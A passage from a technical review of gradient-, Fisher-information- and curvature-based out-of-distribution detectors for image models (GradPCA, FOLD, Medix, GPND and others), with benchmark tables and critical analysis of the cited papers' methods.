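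The rank assumption is also doubtful. Wu and colleagues projected the gradients of new familiar images onto the span of a ten-class network's class-mean gradients. On average, the part outside that span was 68% as long as the whole gradient. This shows that class means can miss a large part of a familiar gradient, though it doesn't test GradPCA directly, because Wu and colleagues used a different output and rescaled the gradients.

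The guarantee applies only to images the detector flags, since an unfamiliar image still passes if its gradient lies inside the subspace. If familiar gradients span every available direction, the detector can't flag anything. Seleznova and colleagues also prove that for every detector there is some unfamiliar distribution on which it does no better than guessing, such as one made up entirely of inputs it accepts.

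### Benchmark results

Seleznova and colleagues compared detectors on six public networks. For each familiar dataset, one network had been pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned, and the other had been trained from scratch. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over four or six unfamiliar datasets:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-10, scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained | CIFAR-100, scratch | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, scratch |
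|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.2 | 90.6 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 61.7 | 71.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 90.4 | 90.7 | 83.7 | 74.7 | 43.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.0 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| GradOrth | 79.7 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 85.5 | 66.1 | 90.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | 93.2 | 84.9 | 87.9 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| GradPCA | 96.0 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 90.2 |

GradPCA was rarely the best method on any one network, but it had the highest average over the six, about 90%, because it never did very badly. DICE, which drops the less important weights of the last layer, reached 91.7% on the ImageNet network trained from scratch but only 34.7% on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network. GAIA, which looks for irregularities in input-gradient maps, reached 97.1% on the CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch, but the same version reached only 64.0% on the pretrained CIFAR-100 network.

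Kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of PCA applied to features, beat GradPCA on three of the six networks. One of those wins is uncertain because the paper's kernel PCA results for the two pretrained CIFAR networks match almost digit for digit, which looks like a copying error.

Nearly all of these tests are far-OOD, and they include the shrunk LSUN pictures that OpenOOD leaves out. Even so, GradPCA had some clear failures. On the pretrained ImageNet network, its AUROC for Places scenes was only 71.6%, with an FPR95 of 83%. In the one near-OOD test, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 93.7% on the pretrained network and 86.3% on the other, compared with 96.0% and 89.4% for nearest neighbours, which use only features.

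GradPCA's performance also depends on how well the classifier has learned its task. Seleznova and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 after replacing some of the labels with random ones. GradPCA's AUROC was 86.5% with correct labels and 60.4% with half of the labels corrupted, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 88% to 41%. The random seed mattered much less, since ten networks trained with different seeds gave AUROCs between 86% and 90%.

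### What a subspace adds in the last layer

GradNorm's last-layer score is a feature norm times a measure of confidence. Subspace methods use more information than these two numbers, but their last-layer scores can also be computed without a gradient.

Take GradOrth first. The last-layer gradient is an outer product $\Omega h^{\top}$, where $h$ is the feature vector and $\Omega$ is the output error, one number per class. Behpour and colleagues find their principal directions from the features of a few training images per class, not from gradients, and project onto those. If $P$ is this projection, then with the L2 norm their score is

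$$\lVert\Omega\,(Ph)^{\top}\rVert=\lVert\Omega\rVert\,\lVert Ph\rVert$$

This is the same product as GradNorm's, except that it uses the L2 norm and keeps only the part of the features inside the familiar subspace. Seleznova and colleagues object that there is no formal reason why directions found in the activations should suit gradients. There is such a reason for the last layer's gradient, because each of its rows is a multiple of $h$.

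The same algebra applies to GradPCA's default version. A classifier has many logits, so GradPCA has to combine them into a single output $f$. The paper describes the default in three ways, as the largest logit, the average and the sum. For the sum, the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is just the feature vector repeated once per class, and the average only divides this by $C$. All the repetitions cancel in the score:

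$$s(x)=\frac{\lVert P_\mu(h-\bar h)\rVert}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean feature vector and $P_\mu$ projects onto the main directions among the class means. The detector is then PCA on class-mean features and no longer depends on the confidence.

The gradient of the largest logit has $h$ in the row of the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. If the network classifies its training images correctly, the score becomes the cosine between $h$ and the mean features of the predicted class, apart from the subtraction of the mean. The kernel's blocks also appear automatically, because the gradients of two images with different predicted classes have no nonzero entries in common.

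On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's last layer has about two million weights, but the gradient of the average logit with respect to those weights contains only 2,048 different numbers. These last-layer gradients are therefore an exception to Seleznova and colleagues' argument that gradients should be harder to imitate than features because they have many more dimensions.

A last-layer subspace can detect unfamiliar images that GradNorm misses. A CIFAR-10 network may compute ten logits from hundreds of features, so many changes to the features leave every logit the same. An unfamiliar image could therefore have the same logits and feature norm as a familiar one, but features that lie outside the familiar subspace. If two images have the same features, however, they can't be distinguished by last-layer gradients. Images of dogs whose features overlap with those of cats would still pass as familiar.

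### Gradients from earlier layers

As with GradNorm, the reduction to last-layer features doesn't hold for earlier layers. Wu and colleagues use the gradient of the whole network. They differentiate the negative energy score, which gives

$$-\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_\theta f_k$$

and rescale each entry by its typical size on the training data. To reduce the dimension, they use either PCA or the class-mean gradients. With 200 principal directions, the part left outside was only 8% as long as the gradient, for both training and test images. The measurement covered familiar images only, so it shows that the subspace fits them but not that it excludes unfamiliar ones.

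The shortened gradients then replace features as the input to existing detectors. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, this raised AUROC from 93.3% to 95.5% for ReAct and from 85.3% to 88.1% for nearest neighbours, but lowered it from 64.1% to 49.3% for the Mahalanobis detector, which is no better than guessing. MSP rose from 82.8% to 91.9%, but that version needs a new linear classifier trained on the gradients, so the extra training may account for part of the gain. The 11-point reduction in FPR95 reported in the previous section comes from an ensemble that combines gradients with ordinary features.

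GradPCA's own layer tests are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, using gradients from the last of four blocks raised the pretrained network's AUROC from 96.0% to 98.0%. For the network trained from scratch, the third block gave the highest AUROC, 96.4%, compared with 92.9% for the default. The second block gave only 54.4%, and the first gave 44.2%.

There is no known rule for choosing the layer in advance, and Seleznova and colleagues recommend trying several. They found the best layers using the same unfamiliar images they tested on, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. Because they didn't also run PCA on the features of the same blocks, it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from gradients and how much from using an earlier layer.

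### Memory and computing time

On an RTX A6000 graphics card, preparing GradPCA takes about 2 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 90 minutes for ImageNet. A random tenth of the ImageNet training images worked as well as all of them. At test time, GradPCA processed 2,654 CIFAR-10 images per second with a ResNetV2-50, compared with 2,831 for MSP. On ImageNet, it processed 128 per second, compared with 476 for the energy score and 89 for nearest neighbours.

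Memory grows with the square of the number of classes, because more classes mean both more directions and a larger last layer. Seleznova and colleagues give a worst case of 78 MB for CIFAR-100 and 7.5 GB for ImageNet. On the ImageNet network trained from scratch, keeping 90% of the variation instead of 99% cut the number of directions from 432 to 132 and lowered AUROC from 90.2% to 87.5%. If the output is the average logit, most of this storage is unnecessary, because the thousand class means consist of repeated feature vectors. Storing one copy of each vector takes about 8 MB in total.

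GradOrth also needs few computing resources. It uses features from ten images per class on ImageNet, and its subspace has at most 2,048 dimensions. Gradients of the whole network take much more memory. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so a thousand class-mean gradients would take around 100 GB, and Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the subspace across several graphics cards.

### Gradient Short-Circuit

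Gradient Short-Circuit uses the gradient of the predicted class's logit to find the features that affect this logit most, removes them, and checks how much confidence is left. It doesn't compare the image with the training set. Gu and colleagues assume that high confidence on unfamiliar images comes from a few accidental activations, while support for familiar images is spread more evenly.

Suppose the predicted logit is a weighted sum of four features, so its gradient with respect to them is the weights, (2, 1, 1, 1). An unfamiliar image with features (3, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and a familiar one with features (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5) both get a logit of 7. Setting the first feature, which has the largest gradient, to zero lowers the logit to 1 for the unfamiliar image and to 5 for the familiar one.

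By default, the method sets the most sensitive 5% of the features to zero. Gu and colleagues also describe two alternatives, a small step against the gradient and the removal of the features' whole component along it. Instead of running the rest of the network again, the method estimates the new logits from the change $\Delta F$ in the features:

$$f'\approx f+J_F\,\Delta F$$

where $J_F$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the features. The energy score of $f'$ then decides whether to accept the image.

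This shortcut may save less computation than it seems to. The backward pass for the predicted class gives only one row of $J_F$, but the formula needs a row for every class. If only the last layer comes after the edited features, the rows are that layer's weights and the estimate is exact, but the method then removes the same features from every image with the same predicted class. Editing features further from the output avoids this, but the other rows then take extra computation and the estimate is no longer exact.

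On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Gradient Short-Circuit had an average FPR95 of 7.9%, compared with 26.6% for the energy score without the edit and 13.9% for the best competing method. On CIFAR-100 the three figures were 23.2%, 68.5% and 28.3%. The unfamiliar images were again mainly far-OOD, such as house numbers, scenes and textures.

### Medix: filtering a mixed set of images

A deployed system may collect many unlabelled images, some of them unfamiliar. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to pick out the likely unfamiliar ones and then trains a detector on them. Unlike the other methods in this section, it needs an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images.

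The method first averages the loss gradients of the labelled training images. For the unlabelled images, it uses the predicted class as the label and takes the median of their gradients for each weight. A median is less sensitive to outliers than a mean. If four images have gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 50 for some weight, the mean is 14 but the median is 2.5.

Medix then tests how much closer the median gradient would move to the training average if it removed each image in turn. It discards the images whose removal reduces this distance most, and repeats the process until the improvement becomes small. The discarded images serve as examples of unfamiliar data for training the final detector. A classifier's average loss gradient is usually close to zero at the end of training, so the distance may mostly reflect the median gradient's size rather than its direction.

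Abbas and colleagues prove loose limits on the filter's errors. If a share $\pi$ of the mixture is unfamiliar, the limit on the share of familiar images wrongly discarded includes the term $\pi/(1-\pi)$, and the limit on the share of unfamiliar images wrongly kept includes $(1-\pi)/(2\pi)$. With $\pi=0.4$, these terms alone are 67% and 75%. Both are below 100% only if $\pi$ is between one third and one half, and the main experiments use one half, where the first term reaches 100%. The proofs also concern an ideal filter that knows how many familiar images there are, not the step-by-step procedure that Medix runs.

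On CIFAR-100, Medix reached an average FPR95 of 5.4%, compared with 6.7% for WOODS, an earlier method that also learns from a mixture, and 42.8% for the best method that used only familiar data. The mixture contained images from the same unfamiliar dataset as the test, so Medix had trained on examples of what it had to detect. WOODS had the same advantage, but post-hoc detectors did not, so the comparison with them isn't fair. Abbas and colleagues report that Medix also beats its competitors when the unfamiliar test dataset was not in the mixture.

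## Fisher information and loss curvature as measures of novelty

A subspace detector such as GradPCA keeps some gradient directions and drops the rest. Fisher information allows a finer comparison because it weights each direction by how much the gradients of familiar inputs vary along it. An input looks novel if its gradient is large in directions where those gradients are small. For classifiers, Fisher information is closely related to the curvature of the loss, which the detector FOLD uses as its score.

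### The score statistic

Let $\ell(x)=\log p_\theta(x)$ be the log-likelihood that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to an input $x$. The Fisher information matrix $F$ and the score statistic $S$ are

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell(y)\,\nabla_\theta\ell(y)^{\top}\big],\qquad S(x)=\nabla_\theta\ell(x)^{\top}F^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(x)$$

The expectation is over inputs $y$ drawn from the model. Their average gradient is zero, so $F$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients, and $S$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance of one gradient from zero. In statistics, "score" means the gradient of the log-likelihood. C. R. Rao introduced the test in 1948.

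Suppose a model has two weights, and gradients from familiar inputs have a variance of 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. An input with gradient (10, 0) has a score statistic of only $10^2/100=1$, because a value of 10 is ordinary for the first weight. An input with gradient (0, 5) has a score statistic of $5^2/1=25$. The score statistic therefore ranks the second input as more novel, although the first has the larger gradient norm.

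The statistic also depends on correlations between the gradients for different weights. If the gradients for two weights each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, they usually have the same sign on familiar inputs. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same length, but the statistic is 1.05 for the first and 20 for the second.

The Mahalanobis detector's score is closely related to $S$. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the gradient with respect to $\mu$ is $\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$ and the Fisher matrix is $\Sigma^{-1}$, so $S$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from $x$ to the mean. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) shows that the detector's score is approximately a Fisher statistic if the features form well-separated Gaussian clusters of equal size.

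### What the approximations discard

The full matrix has one row and one column per weight. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, calculate that a model with 44 million weights would need about 7,700 terabytes to store it. Inverting it may also be impossible in principle, because different settings of a deep network's weights can produce the same distribution. Detectors therefore use a substitute:

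- The identity matrix turns $S$ into the squared gradient norm and ignores both scale and correlation.
- A diagonal matrix keeps a separate variance for each weight but ignores correlations. It would give (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same statistic, 2.
- A single number per layer corrects for differences in scale between layers, but not within them.
- A low-rank sketch keeps the directions with the most Fisher information, including their correlations, and treats all other directions alike.

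Dauncey and colleagues justify the layer-wise version by sampling parts of the matrix, where the diagonal entries were about five times as large as the others. That difference may be too small, because many small correlations can add up. If all the other entries were positive and a fifth the size of the diagonal ones, a layer with 1,000 weights would have one direction with about 250 times the variance of any other. Entries of mixed sign would partly cancel.

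### Why likelihood fails as a detector

Many generative models can compute the likelihood of an image under the distribution they learned from their training data. Low likelihood is an unreliable sign of novelty, because these models often assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. In experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, a model trained on CIFAR-10 needed an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode CIFAR-10 images and only 2.39 bits for SVHN house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Dauncey and colleagues reproduced the effect with Glow, an invertible network, and with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise.

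One reason is that these models give simple images high likelihoods, with constant images among the highest. Another is that a probability density depends on how the data are represented. Converting the first 20 CIFAR-10 test images from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and brightness changed their encoding length by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per value, while the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is only 1.07.

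The parameter gradient doesn't have this second problem. If an invertible function $T$ re-encodes the image as $t=T(x)$, then

$$\log p_\theta(t)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term doesn't contain the weights, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. This is an argument for using gradients, though it doesn't show that unfamiliar images have larger ones.

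A simpler remedy is the typicality test, which measures how far $\ell(x)$ is from its average on familiar data, and so flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, for example, the origin has the highest density but is very untypical, because nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it.

### Combining the score statistic with typicality

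Bergamin and colleagues use both tests because each can miss inputs that the other detects. In their example, the model is the same Gaussian, with the mean as its only parameter. The gradient is then $x$ and the score statistic is $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which is zero at the origin. The score test therefore accepts the origin as familiar, while the typicality test rejects it.

For the opposite failure, they take two inputs whose coordinates have the magnitudes expected under the Gaussian but are all positive. Each input has an ordinary length, so the typicality test does not flag them. The score test adds the two gradients before squaring, and because the coordinates no longer cancel, its statistic is about 3.3 per dimension instead of 2. This example needs at least two inputs, because for a single input both tests in this Gaussian model use only its length.

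To combine the tests, Bergamin and colleagues convert each result into a p-value, the share of familiar validation images with a result at least as extreme. Fisher's method then computes $-2(\ln p_1+\ln p_2)$, which follows a known distribution if the tests are independent. In the model the paper examines, the two statistics were almost uncorrelated on familiar images (correlation −0.014). P-values of 0.04 and 0.10, for example, combine to about 0.026.

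The experiments use a diagonal Fisher matrix estimated from the training data. The table gives AUROC in percent for single images with PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Gradient norm | Score statistic | Typicality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 7.6 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 83.1 | 93.7 |
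| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 15.7 | 79.2 | 70.7 | 65.0 | 73.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.2 | 26.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 53.3 | 54.6 | 55.4 |

The third row is the best evidence for the Fisher weighting. The plain gradient norm ranks CIFAR-10 photographs as more familiar than the SVHN house numbers the model was trained on, and the diagonal weighting corrects this. But when the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is the novel data, the weighting makes detection worse. Bergamin and colleagues suspect that the diagonal approximation is less accurate for the larger models that natural images require.

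No version was useful on the near-OOD pair, where the combined test stayed below 60% for every model tried, including Glow and a variational autoencoder. The score statistic was also unstable. Two checkpoints of one Glow model had the same test likelihood, but the statistic's AUROC on SVHN was 79.4% for one and 68.9% for the other.

P-values are useful in practice because standard procedures can use them to limit the share of familiar images among those flagged. But a weak detector flags few images under such a limit. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, limits below 20% led to only five flagged images, all of them familiar.

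### Gradient norms layer by layer

Dauncey and colleagues found that gradient norms differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so a few layers dominate the total norm. Their detector treats each layer separately:

1. Compute the squared gradient norm $f_j(x)$ of the log-likelihood for each layer $j$.
2. On held-out familiar images, fit a normal distribution to $\log f_j$ for each layer.
3. Score a new image by the negative sum of the log-densities of its values, so that a higher score means less familiar.

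Multiplying a layer's gradients by a constant shifts all its logarithms equally and leaves the score unchanged. The fitted distributions also make the test two-sided, so an unusually small gradient counts as evidence of novelty, which a plain score test would not detect. Adding the log-densities assumes that layers are independent. Neighbouring layers were strongly correlated, but the correlation fell quickly with the distance between layers.

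The evaluation used five datasets: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CelebA (celebrity faces), GTSRB (traffic signs), and ImageNet32 (ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels). Models trained on each dataset were tested against the other four, giving 20 pairs. With Glow, the method beat the typicality test on 17 pairs for single images, and averaging the published results gives an AUROC of 85% for the method and 73% for the typicality test. With diffusion models, it beat the test on only 10 pairs, and the averages were 73% and 70%. The diffusion experiments used only the term for the last denoising step because computing the full likelihood takes about a minute per image.

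Some results were no better than guessing, such as the AUROC of 51.6% when a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 was used to detect faces. Scoring five images together raised this to 95.3%, but that requires knowing that all five come from the same source. Dauncey and colleagues also question whether a model trained on CIFAR-10 should reject ImageNet32 pictures at all, since the two collections don't clearly differ in content.

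### Partly trained models

The argument for gradient norms assumes that training has reached an optimum, where familiar images produce small gradients. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, tested whether detection needs a fully trained model. They trained Glow for 250 epochs, meaning passes through the training data, and computed the same layer-wise score at earlier checkpoints. The AUROCs for single images, in percent, include these:

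| Training data | Epochs | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | – | 98.5 | 97.7 | 95.6 | 98.3 |
| SVHN | 250 | – | 93.8 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 86.5 | 54.1 | – | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 81.9 | 41.4 | – | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet32 | 40 | 89.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| ImageNet32 | 250 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |

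Training for ten epochs on SVHN gave better detection than training for 250, although the longer training produced better images. Montazeran and Köthe suggest that the score responds mainly to colours, textures and simple structures, which a model learns early. But early stopping made detection worse for CIFAR-10 against ImageNet32 and for ImageNet32 against SVHN. The reported checkpoints also differ between datasets and batch sizes, and the paper gives no rule for choosing a checkpoint using only familiar data.

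The ImageNet32 rows are hard to reconcile with the earlier study by Dauncey and colleagues, which used the same kind of model and score but reported an AUROC of only 43.8% on CIFAR-10 and 30.0% on CelebA. Image processing is one possible cause. When Bergamin and colleagues shrank CelebA faces by two methods, the likelihood of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 53.4% with one and 93.6% with the other. An almost perfect separation of CIFAR-10 from ImageNet32 may therefore reflect how the images were resized more than what they show.

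### Fisher information in classifiers

A classifier has no likelihood for the image itself, only probabilities for the labels. Its Fisher matrix for one image averages over labels drawn from its own prediction:

$$F(x)=\sum_y p_y\,\nabla_\theta\log p_y\,\nabla_\theta\log p_y^{\top}=J_\theta^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)J_\theta$$

Here $J_\theta$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is also the part of the weight Hessian that doesn't depend on the target, so for classifiers Fisher information is a form of loss curvature.

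Detectors use this matrix in two ways. One is to sum it over the training set to find which weight changes the training data rule out. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduces SCOD (Sketching Curvature for OoD Detection), which does this for any pretrained network. SCOD follows the same idea as the variance formula $g^{\top}\Sigma g$ discussed with parameter gradients. Grünefeld and colleagues set the weights' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to a multiple of the identity matrix, while SCOD estimates it from a low-rank sketch of the summed Fisher matrix.

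Let the sketch contain directions $u_j$ with Fisher information $\lambda_j$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of each weight before training. For a single output, the estimated variance is

$$g^{\top}\Sigma g=\sigma^2\left(\lVert g\rVert^2-\sum_j\frac{\sigma^2\lambda_j}{1+\sigma^2\lambda_j}\,(u_j\cdot g)^2\right)$$

The sum removes most of the gradient along directions that the training data determine well. The remainder lies mainly outside the familiar subspace, as in GradPCA, but is measured by its length instead of as a share of the whole gradient. For example, with $\sigma^2=1$ and $\lambda=99$ in the only sketched direction, a gradient of length 5 gives a variance of 0.25 if it lies along that direction and 25 if it is perpendicular to it.

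The sketch can grow as new data arrive, without another pass over the old data. Sharma and colleagues report detection as good as or better than that of existing approaches, with less computation. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduces FOLD, nevertheless describes such methods as too demanding for real-time use.

The other way is to measure the size of $F(x)$ for the new image alone. Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, use its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, and find it larger for unfamiliar inputs. They show that the trace connects feature magnitude with output uncertainty. For the weights of the last layer, the connection follows directly from the definition:

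$$\mathrm{tr}\,F(x)=\lVert h\rVert_2^2\,\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

The second factor is ExGrad's output factor, and the product has the same weakness. Suppose a familiar image has a squared feature norm of 100 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while an unfamiliar one has 10 and 0.5. Their traces are 10 and 5, so the familiar image looks more novel. Nguyen and colleagues also analyse the limits of the product and extend their theory to scores that add the two signals, which lets a detector give each signal its own weight and direction.

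### Curvature measurements and the FOLD score

The FOLD study estimated the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian, which is the loss's curvature along its steepest-curving direction, for ResNets on the OpenOOD datasets. ImageNet-200 followed the same pattern as the three training sets here:

| Training data | Familiar | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
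| ImageNet-1K | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

On CIFAR-100, much of the increase in the eigenvalue for far-OOD data comes from the two digit datasets. The eigenvalue was 2,843 for MNIST and 4,766 for SVHN, but only 937 for Textures and 845 for Places365. The last two values are not far above the 769 for Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD dataset.

Each eigenvalue describes the loss averaged over a dataset, so it can't be used to decide whether to accept a single image. The study also plotted the trace of the Hessian for individual images, which was usually smaller for familiar images, but reported no AUROC for it. The paper also doesn't specify which labels, if any, the loss used for unfamiliar images, although the weight Hessian partly depends on them.

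FOLD itself avoids the weight Hessian by differentiating with respect to the features. Its loss is the energy score $L=\log\sum_k e^{f_k}$, which needs no label and has the same second derivatives with respect to the logits as the classification loss, $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$. The last layer is linear, $f=Wh+b$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_h^2L=W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)W$$

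FOLD's score is the trace of this matrix. Writing $w_k$ for the weight vector of class $k$ and $\bar w=\sum_k p_kw_k$ for their average under the prediction, the trace is

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_h^2L=\sum_k p_k\,\lVert w_k-\bar w\rVert^2=\frac12\sum_{j,k}p_jp_k\,\lVert w_j-w_k\rVert^2$$

The weights are the same for every image, so two images with the same probabilities get the same score. If all the weight vectors were equally far apart, the score would be a constant times $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, a measure of uncertainty.

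When the distances between the classes' weight vectors are unequal, the score also depends on which classes the network confuses. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between two dog breeds and 4 between either breed and a truck. An even split between the breeds then scores 0.25, and an even split between one breed and the truck scores 1, although MSP is 50% in both cases. FOLD therefore gives a lower score to confusion between similar classes.

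FOLD divides the features by a power of their length before computing the probabilities. This normalisation, discussed with feature norms, in effect gives each image its own temperature. The score needs no backward pass and takes about as long to compute as ordinary classification.

The paper supports the score with a theorem about two Gaussian classes centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The unfamiliar classes have centres $\pm cR\mu$, where $R$ is a rotation and $c$ a scale. The expected trace is at least as large for unfamiliar data if

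$$c\,\lvert\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}R\mu\rvert\le\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

This condition requires the unfamiliar centres to lie no further from the decision boundary than the familiar ones, which nearly amounts to assuming that the network is less confident about the unfamiliar data. If $c=2$ and there is no rotation, the unfamiliar data lie further out and the inequality reverses. The network is then overconfident far from the training data, as Hein and colleagues described, and FOLD's curvature score would make the same error.

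Curvature doesn't always rise with distance from the training data. On CIFAR-100, the average feature-Hessian trace was 0.55 for familiar images, 1.39 for near-OOD images and 1.26 for far-OOD ones.

### How much curvature adds to confidence

FOLD averaged an AUROC of 87.2% over OpenOOD's four training sets, compared with 86.2% for nearest neighbours, 86.3% for ReAct and 84.4% for MSP. Combining FOLD with ReAct raised the average to 87.9%.

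FOLD's normalisation exponent was tuned on OpenOOD's validation images, some of which are unfamiliar. The AUTOFOLD variant chooses the exponent from familiar images alone. It removes the correct class's logit from each image's output to imitate an unknown class, then picks the exponent that best separates the altered outputs from the originals. AUTOFOLD averaged 86.2%, the same as nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it reached only 71.0%, compared with 78.1% for the tuned version, so removing a logit imitated new classes poorly there.

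Comparing FOLD with the trace of the logit Hessian, which equals $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, shows what the class weights contribute. The weights made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (92.5% for both) and added 0.7 points on CIFAR-100, 2.3 on ImageNet-200 and 1.6 on ImageNet-1K. They matter more with many related classes, as the dog example would suggest. The average gain is 1.1 points, calculated from these four results because the paper's printed averages don't match them.

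Most of FOLD's improvement over MSP comes from normalising the features. MSP with normalised features gained 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on ImageNet-200, compared with FOLD's total gains of 2.6 and 1.2. Replacing the top probability with the curvature score therefore added less than half a point on each dataset.

On near-OOD images, the AUROCs in percent were:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | MSP | Nearest neighbours | FOLD |
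|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 89.7 | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.9 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 82.1 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 80.4 | 77.0 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 86.3 | 86.1 | 87.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard | 72.1 | 62.6 | 74.0 |
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | 80.0 | 79.6 | 82.8 |

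FOLD beat MSP on seven of the eight pairs, by at most three points. Its advantage over the nearest-neighbour detector came mainly from SSB-hard, where that detector did worse than MSP. On the four CIFAR pairs, FOLD and the nearest-neighbour detector were within about a point of each other.

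## Jacobians of generative models: distance from the data manifold and local dimension

Classifier-based detectors such as FOLD use the data manifold only for intuition. A generative model learns an approximation of the manifold, so a detector can use the model's derivatives to estimate how far an image lies from the manifold and the manifold's dimension near that image. These estimates help with detection only if unfamiliar images lie off the manifold or on an unusual part of it.

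### Directions along the manifold and off it

A decoder is a network $g$ that turns a short code $z$ of $d$ numbers into an image of $D$ pixel values. Each column of its $D \times d$ Jacobian $J=\partial g/\partial z$ describes how the image changes when one number in the code changes. The columns span the tangent space, the flat approximation to the manifold at $g(z)$.

The singular value decomposition $J=USV^{\top}$ replaces these columns with perpendicular directions. Each singular value $s_i$ is the distance the image moves in the $i$-th direction per unit change in the code. If the code has two numbers and the singular values are 5 and 0.001, changing the code hardly moves the image in the second direction, so the manifold is almost one-dimensional there.

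For a small example, suppose images had two pixels and the decoder were the curve $g(z)=(3z,\,2z^2)$. At $z=1$ the curve passes through (3, 2) and the Jacobian is (3, 4), so the only singular value is 5. The unit direction along the curve is (0.6, 0.8), and the one off it is (−0.8, 0.6). A new point at (4, 2.5) is displaced from (3, 2) by (1, 0.5), which splits into

$$1(0.6)+0.5(0.8)=1.0\ \text{along},\qquad 1(-0.8)+0.5(0.6)=-0.5\ \text{off}$$

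Changing the code by 1.0/5 = 0.2 accounts for the first part. The second part remains for any choice of code, apart from a small correction because the curve bends.

### Scoring the two parts separately

Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders*, built a detector, GPND, on this split. It uses an autoencoder, which pairs the decoder with an encoder that turns images into codes. Two extra networks push the codes towards a normal distribution and the decoded images towards realism during training. For a test image $x$, GPND does the following:

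1. Encode $x$ as $z$, and decode $z$ to get a nearby point on the manifold.
2. Compute the decoder's Jacobian at $z$ and its singular values.
3. Estimate the density along the manifold as $p_Z(z)/(s_1\cdots s_d)$, where $p_Z$ is the density of the training codes.
4. Measure the length $r$ of the part off the manifold, and estimate its density from the lengths found in training images.
5. Multiply the two densities, and flag the image if the product is below a threshold.

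The division in step 3 is necessary because the decoder stretches the codes. A singular value of 5 spreads the same probability over five times the length. Step 5 assumes that the noise pushing images off the manifold is independent of their position along it.

Step 4 spreads the density of $r$ evenly over a sphere in $D-d$ dimensions. With 784 pixel values and a 16-number code, a 1% increase in $r$ makes that sphere's surface area about 2,000 times larger, so the part off the manifold can easily dominate the product. Both parts were nevertheless important in an ablation on digits.

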